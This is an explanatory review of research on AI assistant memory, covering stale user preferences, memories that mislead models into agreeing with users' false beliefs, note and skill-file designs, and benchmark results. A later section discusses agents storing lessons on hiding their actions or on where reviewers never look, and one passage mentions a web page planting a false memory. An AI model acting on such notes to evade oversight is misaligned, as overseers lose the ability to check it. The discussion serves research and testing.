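A preference can be stored correctly, suit the task, and still be out of date. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who tells the assistant that she likes savoury food. Later she talks about trying nearby bakeries, which makes the preference uncertain, and finally she revises it by saying that she now enjoys sweet things.

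People want an assistant to treat a preference differently depending on whether it is established, uncertain or revised. When the preference was established, annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were replies that asked a question, checked the preference or offered several options. When eight models wrote their own replies, people found the approach acceptable in 83% of replies for established preferences, 37% for uncertain ones and 48% for revised ones. The models mostly kept acting on the old preference.

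Yet when the same models only had to choose among four prepared replies, they picked an acceptable one at least 82% of the time at every stage, compared with 50% for random choice. When told which approach to take, they carried it out in 95% of cases. So the models can recognise and carry out the right approach, but they don't choose it unprompted. Unlike in the test with formal letters, better instructions didn't reliably help, and neither did worked examples or a structured history of the user's preferences. Further training did help. With unfamiliar users and conversation styles, it closed a third of the gap in how acceptable people would find the replies.

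Users' preferences often change without their telling the assistant. An investor who was happy with risk may feel differently after a crash. *FinPerMA* (2026) simulates 276 investors whose preferences shift in response to events, and asks seven leading models 2,994 questions about them. No model scored above about 47%, even with the investor's whole history in its context. Memory systems that write summaries often kept the facts but lost the signs of what the investor now wanted. A simple search of the original text could beat these systems, and by a wider margin after a shock.

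An outdated stored preference can make an assistant less accurate than having no memory. *TEPA* (2026) tested memory systems on users who had reversed their preferences, and gave the systems fresh feedback in the current session. After a full reversal, a system that only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, against 83.7% for a system with no memory, which used only the fresh feedback. Replacing the old entry with the newest one helped, but the system still did worse than the one without memory. The old preference is still on topic, so a search based on relevance keeps finding it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes the same failure with interests that had expired. Assistants built whole replies around car shipping or a cruise that the user was no longer planning.

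### Correct answers with and without preferences

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether the assistant still gets ordinary problems right. It takes 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and pairs each problem with ten invented users, for 10,000 combinations. The users differ in how much technical jargon and reassurance they want in an explanation, and in whether they want analogies, but the correct answer to a problem is the same for all of them.

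The study ran 21 models under three conditions. The normalised gains below treat 100% as the highest possible score.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 65.2% | | |
| Preferences given in advance | 61.8% | −0.034 | −0.10 |
| Model asks the user about preferences first | 60.1% | −0.051 | −0.15 |

The middle row is the closest to how memory works in a product, since the model gets the preferences as text before it starts. Two thirds of the total loss already appears in that row, so the extra conversation can't be the main cause. Asking the user questions didn't reliably help either, since in 61 of 210 combinations of model and test, the answers after asking fitted the user's preferences less well than generic answers did. Models asked only about one and a half questions on average, although they had up to five turns.

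The average combines very different results across subjects. Li and colleagues report a loss of 12.1% on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students, and a gain of 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They conjecture that the difference comes from training. Companies train models heavily on mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on its own attempts, and this may lead it to rely on a narrow set of methods that work. A user who knows no calculus would then require the model to use a method it has practised less and handles badly.

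This is plausible, but at least three duller explanations fit the same numbers:

- The problem may really have become harder. Without calculus, some problems need a longer and more error-prone solution, and a human tutor would make more mistakes too.
- A wish for a short or simple explanation may remove intermediate steps that the model needed. This should affect older models most, since they do all their working in the visible answer.
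- Any extra text might distract the model, and the study had no control run with an irrelevant profile of the same length.

If the training explanation is right, reasoning models such as o3 should lose more accuracy on AIME than older models such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, but an average over 21 models can't show whether they do. Li and colleagues also forced models to ask a fixed number of questions and found that mathematics still suffered while social reasoning improved. They take this as a sign of a deep incompatibility between formal reasoning and personalisation. But that experiment measured how well the answers matched the user's preferences, so it does little to explain why fewer answers were correct.

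Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for distraction in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models questions from three standard tests (CommonsenseQA, one on school mathematics and one on general knowledge), rewritten to sound like a user's own. The models saw a user profile, some retrieved memories, both, or neither. By design, the memories were close to the question's topic but contained nothing that would help answer it. Profiles, which listed attributes such as age, profession and health, caused the largest falls in accuracy.

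So irrelevant text can lower the score even when it doesn't put a difficult constraint on the explanation. This also makes the gain on CommonsenseQA less certain. Perhaps a description of how someone likes things explained helps with questions about everyday life, while a list of personal attributes doesn't. The gain may also be specific to the 100 questions tested. Wang and colleagues chose memories that were likely to mislead the model, so an ordinary user's profile would probably lower accuracy less than theirs did.

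Taken at face value, a loss of 3.4 points is large enough to matter to a company choosing between two models, though a user wouldn't notice it.

### Memories that bend the facts

The losses are much bigger when a memory points to a wrong answer. Say a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall can be seen from space, and now asks whether that is true. The memory is relevant, and a search will find it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a relevant memory from evidence.

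On factual questions of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly without memory. Connecting it to any of seven memory systems lowered its score to between 56.3% and 63.4%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 49.1% to between 26.0% and 36.0%. Plain retrieval and leaving the whole conversation in the context also lowered the scores.

The errors tended to match the misleading memory of the user, whereas distraction alone would produce errors in all directions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%, and with every system this rise was at least as large as the fall in accuracy. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which assistants answer from what the user has said before instead of from the facts. It also reports that intervening inside the model can restore factual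 accuracy while preserving personalisation, so the loss may be avoidable.

These figures are worst cases because Xiang and colleagues wrote every question so that a misleading memory would be available. Most questions people ask have no such memory attached. The figures show what happens when a user's mistaken belief is stored and comes up again, but not how often that happens.

A stronger model solves part of the problem. In another set of tasks, the context contained both verified evidence and a conflicting memory, for example the specifications of two laptops and the user's preference for the worse one. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both every time. Qwen3-8B then chose correctly in 26% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 83%. But on the factual questions, A-Mem lowered both models' accuracy by 13 points, so DeepSeek's greater ability to weigh evidence against a memory didn't help when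 the memory came without evidence.

With the whole conversation in the context, a reminder to use memory only when appropriate improved DeepSeek's results on the conflict tasks by 31.6%, but it made the model 13% to 21% worse, depending on the system, at using memory where the user would have wanted it. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10% to 28%, apparently because the question prompted the model to stand by the user's view.

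### How far "only style" holds

The evidence mostly supports Raschka's view that preference memory changes only style and adds no capabilities. Apart from the doubtful gain on CommonsenseQA, none of these tests showed that knowing how a user likes to be answered helps a model solve general problems. Training can still be worthwhile for style, since *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) found that a small adapter trained on each user's history reproduced the user's style better than retrieved text did.

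Tasks about the user are an exception. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models predict what a person would say next in an interview. Access to the earlier conversation and the person's screening answers raised the score by 0.062 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of four model configurations. A stored note of about 100 words did slightly better when it recorded concrete facts than when it described the person's traits, and the unedited record did better than either. Drafting a reply in someone's name or choosing a present for them is also this kind of task, because the correct answer depends partly on the user's tastes, which a model without that information would have to guess.

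The word "only" is the weaker part of Raschka's claim, because a preference about style can also change what an answer contains. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured this with 100 everyday decisions about health, money, safety and similar matters. Each question comes with a short list of critical items, meaning information that protects the user or would change the decision. Only the assistant's memory varies. Two other models grade the answers, and an item counts as missing only if both agree that it is absent. The results below show the effect of adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory.

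| Model | Answers missing a critical item, neutral memory | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A test that only checks whether each statement is true would pass them all, so tests of memory systems should also penalize omissions.

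Short answers can still be complete. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. With the preference for brevity in memory, Gemini answered in 23 words and still included the warning about distance from the house. In a harsher version of the test, where a web page had planted a false memory that the user wanted no warnings at all, Gemini dropped the warning and answered only "Under an eave or awning."

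The same stored preference for short answers also led models to make decisions that belonged to the user. On 20 questions that depend on personal priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy, models with neutral memory almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the preference stored, Gemini did so in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%.

A memory can have such effects without mentioning style. Cahyono compared a description of the user as anxious and not good with numbers against three irrelevant lines, to allow for the extra text. For three of the five models, the share of answers missing a critical item rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. Earlier studies that Cahyono cites found that answers became less complete when the prompt suggested that the user had no medical training, struggled with health information, had less education or wasn't a native speaker.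 These users would find it hardest to supply the missing information themselves. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that stored attributes such as age, occupation and disability changed the reasoning steps that four models gave on open-ended questions more than a meaningless change to the prompt did. Those questions have no correct answer, so some of the changes may have been appropriate.

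Cahyono also compared two remedies for a user who was anxious, liked brevity and had asked the assistant to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to omit information that could affect a decision, and to say so if details were missing. This mostly produced disclaimers. The share of Gemini's answers that omitted something without saying so fell from 54% to 5%, but the share that lacked a critical item fell only from 68% to 58%. In the second remedy, the model listed the points the user must know without seeing the profile, and then wrote the answer in the user's preferred style. This restored more of the missing content than the instruction did in four of the five models.

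## When notes from past work raise performance

Experience memory, the notes and procedures that a system keeps from earlier tasks, improves performance over a baseline without memory much more than stored preferences do. But the gains depend on how the system keeps its notes. With one design, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed a quarter of the gap between its score without memory and the highest possible score, but with another it lost almost two thirds of its winnings at poker.

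### One lesson in five designs

In an invented example, an agent must find the average price of electronics in the product-review database from Continual Learning Bench. It averages the price column and answers $4,350, which the benchmark marks wrong. On the next electronics question, it looks at individual rows, finds a phone cable priced at 899, and works out that the column is in cents. How much of this discovery the agent remembers ten questions later depends on how its memory is designed.

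The simplest design keeps the full history in the context, including the wrong answer, the cable and every failed query. Nothing is lost until the context is full, but the model has to find the lesson in a growing record.

A notepad is a page of notes that the model edits as it works and rereads at the start of the next step. The page might include the line "electronics prices are in cents". If the model doesn't write that line, it won't have the information in later steps.

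*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates the note-taking. The software gives a language model each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and the model extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software looks up the ten most similar ones already stored. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. Later, a search places the best matches in the context, so the agent sees the line about cents only if the search connects it with the current question. The developers tested the software on questions about long conversations, which measures recall but not whether later tasks go better.

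Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, propose a playbook that grows after each task. In their method, ACE, a model does three jobs in turn. It attempts the task, reviews the attempt to find out what helped and what went wrong, and writes any new lesson as a short entry. Ordinary code then merges the entry into the playbook. An invented entry might look like this:

```
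[db-014]  helpful: 3  harmful: 0
In Electronics, the price column is in whole cents.
Divide by 100 before reporting dollars.
```

An entry's counters go up when the model marks it as useful or misleading on a later task. Keeping the entries separate protects them from what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They tested an older method in which the model rewrites all its notes at each step. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes.

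The last design is the skill file, a document that explains when a procedure applies, which steps to follow and what to know beforehand. Some skill files come with scripts the agent can run. The lesson about cents would be one line in a longer file on reporting prices from this database. People write many of these files, but an agent can also write its own.

### Playbooks and the quality of feedback

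In its developers' own tests, ACE raised scores on AppWorld, a set of chores in simulated apps such as email and a file system. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 without a playbook and 59.5 with one that kept growing during the test. About three of those 17 points came from a practice phase beforehand. The agent never saw the correct solutions and learned instead from signals such as whether its code ran.

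ACE had mixed results on two financial tasks when those signals were missing. In one, the model calculates figures from company reports, and ACE raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% without access to correct answers. In the other, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 categories. Here ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% without correct answers, but raised it to 76.7% with them. A wrong label produces no error message, so the model can easily record a mistake as a lesson. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on reliable feedback.

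They also deliberately made the reviewing step produce harmful advice. Accuracy on the labelling task fell to 66.7% when it did this after every example, but was still 76.1% when it did this after every fifth example. A playbook can therefore still be useful with some bad entries if most are sound.

### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, a set of 301 problems in six sequences, is a harder test because a system has to learn while it works and conditions change. If training had already taught a stronger model the structure hidden in each sequence, the model could score higher without learning anything on the job. To prevent this, Asawa and colleagues invented a disease for the medical task and a furniture chain for the sales task. The database uses real Amazon data, which they disguised and padded with decoy columns. For each task, two or three specialists in the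 field checked that the work was realistic and that early lessons would help with later problems.

The bug-fixing task is a partial exception. Its 19 issues come from two public Python projects, tablib and tenacity, and the models' training data may well have included that code. If so, their scores without memory would be higher, and they would have less to learn.

The table shows results for the system with the highest overall gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. The scores are per-problem averages calculated from the published totals.

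| Task | Problems | What there is to discover | Memory wiped | Full history | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 scans | Transmitters that go silent for long periods | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Fixing bugs | 19 issues | Where the code is, which test commands work | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 studies | Risk factors that each study codes differently | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.07 |
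| Querying a database | 40 questions | Table names, units, missing tables | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of each opponent | 2.64 | 2.83 | 0.03 |
| Forecasting sales | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects that stay constant | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The highest possible score is 1 for most tasks, 0.162 for survival and 9.49 for poker, which is scored in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets). The headline figure of 25.4% is the average of the last column. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of it, and the other five tasks average 16%. The gains in poker and survival are small enough that they could be noise.

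In the sales task, the agent sees one store's figures for the past year and must forecast five years of demand at all three stores. The company discards older figures, but the agent's working folder carries over from year to year. In a sample session, the agent has saved three years of data from different stores and fitted a statistical model to them. An agent that starts afresh each year has only one year of figures from one store, so it makes sense that memory helps most on this task.

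### Twelve systems compared

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. They ran each combination five times on each task, except for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which they ran only once on most tasks. The table gives each combination's normalised gain in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
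|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 16.4 ± 3.8 |
| Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | | 9.4 ± 3.0 | |
| Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | | | | |
| ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | | | | |
| Coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | | | |

ACE was also the most expensive, at $62.80 for a full set of tasks, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history. It gained almost nothing on the radio task, where the full history more than doubled GPT-5.4's score. These results are hard to reconcile with ACE's success on AppWorld. The difference may be that AppWorld's rules stay the same throughout, so old entries remain true. The weaker model in the AppWorld test may also have had more to gain from written advice.

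The paper concludes that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notepad and ACE with GPT-5.4, but Mem0 matched its gain at the same cost. Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Asawa and colleagues give slightly different figures, but the intervals are too wide to separate the two. The comparison also favours the full history because the sequences are short. Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years has far more history than fits in a context, so the assistant has to select or compress it.

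The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once per task. They reasoned that the order of the problems can't affect a system without memory, but a single run can't show how much the model's answers vary by chance.

The models tested are out of date. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, although other leaderboards on the same site already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models might write better notes or need them less. The benchmark also hasn't yet tested a system that learns by changing its weights, so its results can't show whether an adapter would have done better than notes.

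### When a lesson goes out of date

Halfway through the database task, a migration makes the agent's note about cents unreliable. It adds a new column with updated electronics prices but leaves the old one in place. An agent that trusts its note can still query the old column and divide by 100, which gives a plausible but outdated price and no error message. Other changes cause similar problems. A new column for verified purchases has entries for only 70% of the rows, and a table of product attributes is still available under a new name but has lost some of its contents.

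Asawa and colleagues found that systems with memory often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A system without memory doesn't have this problem because it has to explore the database anew for every question. The worst case was poker, where the opponent's style changes four times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over the 120 hands without its notepad and 115 with it. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but notes about a previous opponent would be an obvious cause.

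To separate keeping old lessons from absorbing new ones, Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts:

normalised gain = stability + plasticity

Stability is the part of the gain that comes from the first problem after each change in conditions, when the system has only its older notes. Plasticity is the part that comes from all the other problems, when the system has had some feedback on the new conditions. A system that misapplies old lessons can have negative stability and still gain overall, because it recovers on later problems.

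The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning but adapted less well than full history and Claude Code, which adapted best. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These estimates rest on few data points, since the database changes only once in 40 questions. Still, they suggest that a system with a high overall gain won't necessarily have notes that stay useful after a change of employer, software or codebase.

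Two examples from the sales task show how notes fail. An agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. It then scored 0.936, decided that it had underestimated demand for the same product, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Both times, it let one year's result override everything it had seen of long-run demand.

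In the survival task, the agent had to estimate outcomes for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it couldn't observe directly in the current study. It had seen earlier studies that covered the missing variables, and that information would have helped. But it concluded that the 28 groups belonged to some other study, entered the same three figures for all of them, and scored close to zero.

### Skill files written by people and by agents

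The agents in Continual Learning Bench had to find their own lessons. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of skill files, shows how much more agents could gain from better lessons. It covers 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and checking software for vulnerable components, with 100 versions in all. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every version with skill files from different writers. Six models wrote files in four ways, and the figures for those files are averages over the six models.

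| Source of the skill file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No file | 10.2% |
| Model writes it in one pass | 30.4% |
| Model tries the task and revises its own file | 31.1% |
| Model revises with hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Model follows a structured writing process | 27.3% |
| People | 74.5% |

Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a file and could solve with a human-written one. The figures therefore exaggerate how much a skill file would help with an average task. But this selection also makes the comparison with human writers informative, because an agent with suitable instructions could solve every task. The best combination of model and method solved 38.8% of the tasks, which is about 45% of the way from the solve rate without a file to the rate with human-written files.

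The agent-written files failed mostly because they left out part of what the task required. They weren't too specific to the example they came from, since they worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the original. A third of the human-written files included scripts, while almost all the agent-written ones contained only instructions. The agent also used only 60% of the files that came from the method with a teacher, compared with 88% of the human-written ones.

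More capable models didn't reliably write better files. When the files were written in a single pass, the success rate on tasks was 38.8% with files from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.2% with files from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Giving the model more examples to write from didn't help either. In one experiment with office tasks, the success rate was 57% with files based on one example and less than 30% with files based on three or five, apparently because the model wrote vaguer advice to cover all the cases.

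Bad skill files can make an agent perform worse. The benchmark's miscellaneous category has two tasks, organising messy files and simulating temperatures. The agent solved 17% of these without a skill file, between 4% and 15% with agent-written ones, and 65% with human-written ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a rigid procedure hurts when it doesn't match the task, though two tasks are too few to conclude much.

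One model also revised its files over four rounds on the office tasks. Without outside help, its accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When a teacher with access to the human-written file gave it hints, accuracy kept rising. The decline without help agrees with the financial tests of ACE, where lessons without reliable feedback made results worse. But across all six models, the teacher's hints did slightly worse than a single pass.

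### Faster learning within a single run

Newer models seem better at learning from feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents at least 12 hours to work on each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, programming and formal mathematics. An agent can test its work, submit it for a score, and try again. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models made similar first attempts, then measured how many points each model gained in two hours. Between September 2025 and April 2026, this gain grew about eightfold. A trend line through the leading models doubles roughly every three months.

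Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so more frequent submissions don't explain the trend. But similar first attempts don't prove that two models had the same knowledge. The newer one may have been better at interpreting errors once they appeared. Scores out of 100 also can't keep doubling for long.

Averaged over all the tasks, scores follow an S-shaped curve:

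S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

t is the time the agent has spent on the task, S_max is the maximum score it approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Later hours add less than early ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

All this learning happens within one long run, so it isn't user memory in the sense of something kept for a later conversation. But one experiment in *EdgeBench* is direct evidence on the value of notes. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, under two conditions. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything wiped in between. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. This is a stricter comparison than an ordinary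 stateless baseline, because the model without memory had six chances to get a high score.

The same researchers compared versions of the model with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Both versions could save files, but the larger context still raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. So the agent's own notes didn't fully replace the record of what it had done, which fits the results from Continual Learning Bench, where keeping the full history performed strongly.

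### New capability or supplied information

Much of the gain in Continual Learning Bench comes from information the notes supply, most clearly in the radio task. A transmitter that is silent during a scan leaves no trace in it, so even a system that reads scans perfectly would miss it. A system that detected the transmitter an hour earlier needs only a record that it exists.

The database notes also supply facts, but they increase the number of questions the system can answer. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero on a question, meaning it answered incorrectly or used up its 15 queries, and with memory this happened less often. The system could therefore complete tasks it had previously failed under the same query limit, which is a new capability in the sense used here. The published scores combine correct answers with queries saved, so they don't show exactly how many more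 questions it got right.

Skill files can supply procedures as well as facts. Human-written skill files raised the share of solved tasks from 10% to 75%. The versions of each task differed in their data and wording, so listing answers in the files couldn't have produced this gain. The model's weights stayed the same, so these files are an unlock by the standard Raschka applied to tools.

Some of the gain may involve no new information. In the one-pass method, a model writes the file from the task description and one example, before getting any feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38.8% of tasks with files it wrote for itself this way. It presumably already knew most of what it wrote, and writing it down first helped it use that knowledge. This would be elicitation, or bringing out an ability the model already had. The evidence is mixed, because an earlier benchmark that Zhong and colleagues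 cite found no average benefit from such files. Still, a company that tests an agent's notes should include a run in which the agent writes itself instructions without any past experience. Otherwise, the company may credit experience with a gain that came from planning.

Consumer assistants store both preferences and lessons. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces *AgentMemoryBench*, which tests both kinds of memory together on programming, web browsing and long conversations. The benchmark measures improvement, retention, forgetting, use in new situations, and the handling of conflicting information. Its developers argue that a single store handles this mixture poorly, and they propose two stores with a small component that decides which one to consult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a newer benchmark for learning from experience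 over long tasks.

### Lessons that change conduct

A lesson can also change what an agent is willing to do. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues that agents will store beliefs along with skills, and that some beliefs will affect how they pursue their goals. Alignment is how well an AI system's goals match what people intend. An agent that remembers which folder a type of report belongs in could, in the same way, remember how to hide its actions, or the conclusion that AI agents are a kind of person. An agent trained to be honest and helpful to people might then apply those values quite differently, even though its weights had not changed. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

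Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in this way when he wrote this in April 2025. Claude Code now writes its own notes, so the first condition of the argument holds. Herd had little evidence for the rest. He mentioned reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but said he had not looked into them closely and called for experiments. In one small measured example of memory changing behavior, a stored preference for short answers led some models to make choices that belonged to the user.

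One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone can find an outdated or incorrect entry in a playbook and delete it. This works for an error such as a wrong price unit, but less well for an entry such as "the reviewer never opens the log files", which is accurate and saves time but could also teach an agent where nobody will look. Herd expects it will be hard to block such lessons without also blocking useful ones.

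A company could also run its agent on the same tasks with and without the agent's accumulated notes, and count how often it breaks a rule or conceals a failure. If the count is higher with the notes, the company could delete them in batches and repeat the test to find which entries are responsible.

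## Whether stored text can do everything a change of weights can

Human-written skill files raised one agent's success rate from 10% to 75% without any training, so a company whose agent keeps failing may only need better notes. Patel's saxophone analogy implies that an agent would still fail at some tasks however good its notes were. Theorists have found such tasks, but only for very small networks. Other results make the distinction between text and weights less clear, and several methods now convert one into the other.

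### A prompt as evidence about the task

Consider a network whose training data consists only of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a new coin, and every bias (the coin's chance of landing heads) is equally common. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use this setup to work out what a prompt can do. The best possible predictor for such data follows Laplace's rule:

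chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After enough training, a network comes close to this rule. Its weights stay fixed while it reads a sequence, but its predictions adapt to the coin. A prompt in this setting is a string of invented flips placed before the real ones, which acts as further evidence about the coin.

Prompting can bring the model's predictions close to the odds of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads, the first predicted probability of heads is 21/102, or about 0.21. Short prompts are less precise, and the closest that six flips can get is 2/8, or 0.25.

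Prompting fails when the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The best predictor for this bag starts at 0.5 and moves toward 0.8 or 0.2 as the flips reveal which kind of coin it is. Each head multiplies the odds of an 80% coin by four (0.8/0.2), and each tail divides them by four. After six heads and four tails the odds are 16 to 1, so the chance of another head is (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/17, or 0.76. The table compares this predictor with Laplace's rule under different prompts.

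| Real flips so far | Best predictor for the bag | Laplace, no prompt | Laplace, prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails | Laplace, prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

No other string of flips solves the problem. The network's estimate of the bias has a single peak, whatever flips it reads. A prompt can move or narrow that peak, but the correct estimate for this bag has two peaks, one at 0.2 and one at 0.8. In the experiments, even prompts made of 6 or 25 trained vectors (lists of numbers) instead of flips did not produce the best possible predictions. Fine-tuning all the weights did, and so did a LoRA adapter on a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

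The coin network can't take the sentence "half these coins land heads 20% of the time and half 80%" as input, because its only possible inputs are heads and tails. A language model can read the sentence and do the calculation. Genewein and colleagues prove that if a predictor had been trained to treat prompts as programs, a prompt could make it produce any such mixture. They call this construction artificial but suggest that prompting the largest models may be better described as choosing among programs. The coin result is therefore a limit on what one network learned in training, and a model with broader training should have fewer such gaps.

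They also describe a more general limit. If a prompt only selects among behaviours the model has already learned, it can't help with a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the training data. The theory gives a reason to expect some limit, but they admit it is hard to say what counts as new for a large model, so a company can't use the theory to tell whether its own task lies beyond that limit.

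An experiment on real language models fits the idea that prompts select among procedures a model has already learned. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three worked examples of an operation on strings of bits and asked them to complete another. When the operation was XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy substantially more than adding a correct description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print as "XNOR", so the models had presumably learned a procedure that the word could trigger. Someone writing notes for a model should therefore use a method's standard name if it has one. Describing an unfamiliar method in terms of a familiar one might also help, for instance "apply XOR, then flip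 each bit" for XNOR.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each made up mainly of an attention layer and a feed-forward network. For each token, the attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can attend to, and the feed-forward network then transforms the result for that token alone. Within a block, a prompt can affect a token only by contributing to the average, whereas an adapter can change the transformation itself.

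*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to prove that no prompt can make a transformer with a single block fit certain pairs of training examples. The two examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. Because the final token is the same, the prompt contributes the same vector to both averages, and only its share of each average can differ. With the right choice of examples, no single vector can produce both required outputs. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it still contributes only one vector.

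The proof covers prompts made of trained vectors, which can do everything words can and more, so it also covers ordinary text. In the experiment, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, but a rank-2 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward network brought the error below one ten-billionth.

This result is strong, but it applies to a tiny network. For transformers with many blocks, the paper proves a limit only when the size of the weights and prompts is restricted. It also proves that the number of parameters an adapter needs is at most proportional to the number of examples it memorises, and that for some datasets the number a prompt needs is at least proportional. Both can grow at the same rate, so this doesn't show that adapters need fewer parameters than prompts.

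Wang and colleagues also prove something close to the opposite. They construct a special transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any function from a very broad class. Its weights contain a huge catalogue of functions, and the prompt selects one. So what a prompt can't do depends on what the weights already contain, as in the coin example.

Evidence from practical tasks is harder to interpret. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent both by training its weights and by rewriting its scaffold, the instructions and code around the model. The paper reports that training produced patterns "no scaffold edit reaches". In a task on cleaning up biological data, for example, the trained model began rounding its estimates to whole numbers no smaller than zero. The search for better scaffolds had not found this rule, but a person could write it in one line of notes. Training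 also made the model better at distinguishing 191 categories of criminal charge. This example is more convincing, because it would be much harder to write down every distinction between neighbouring types of theft or fraud.

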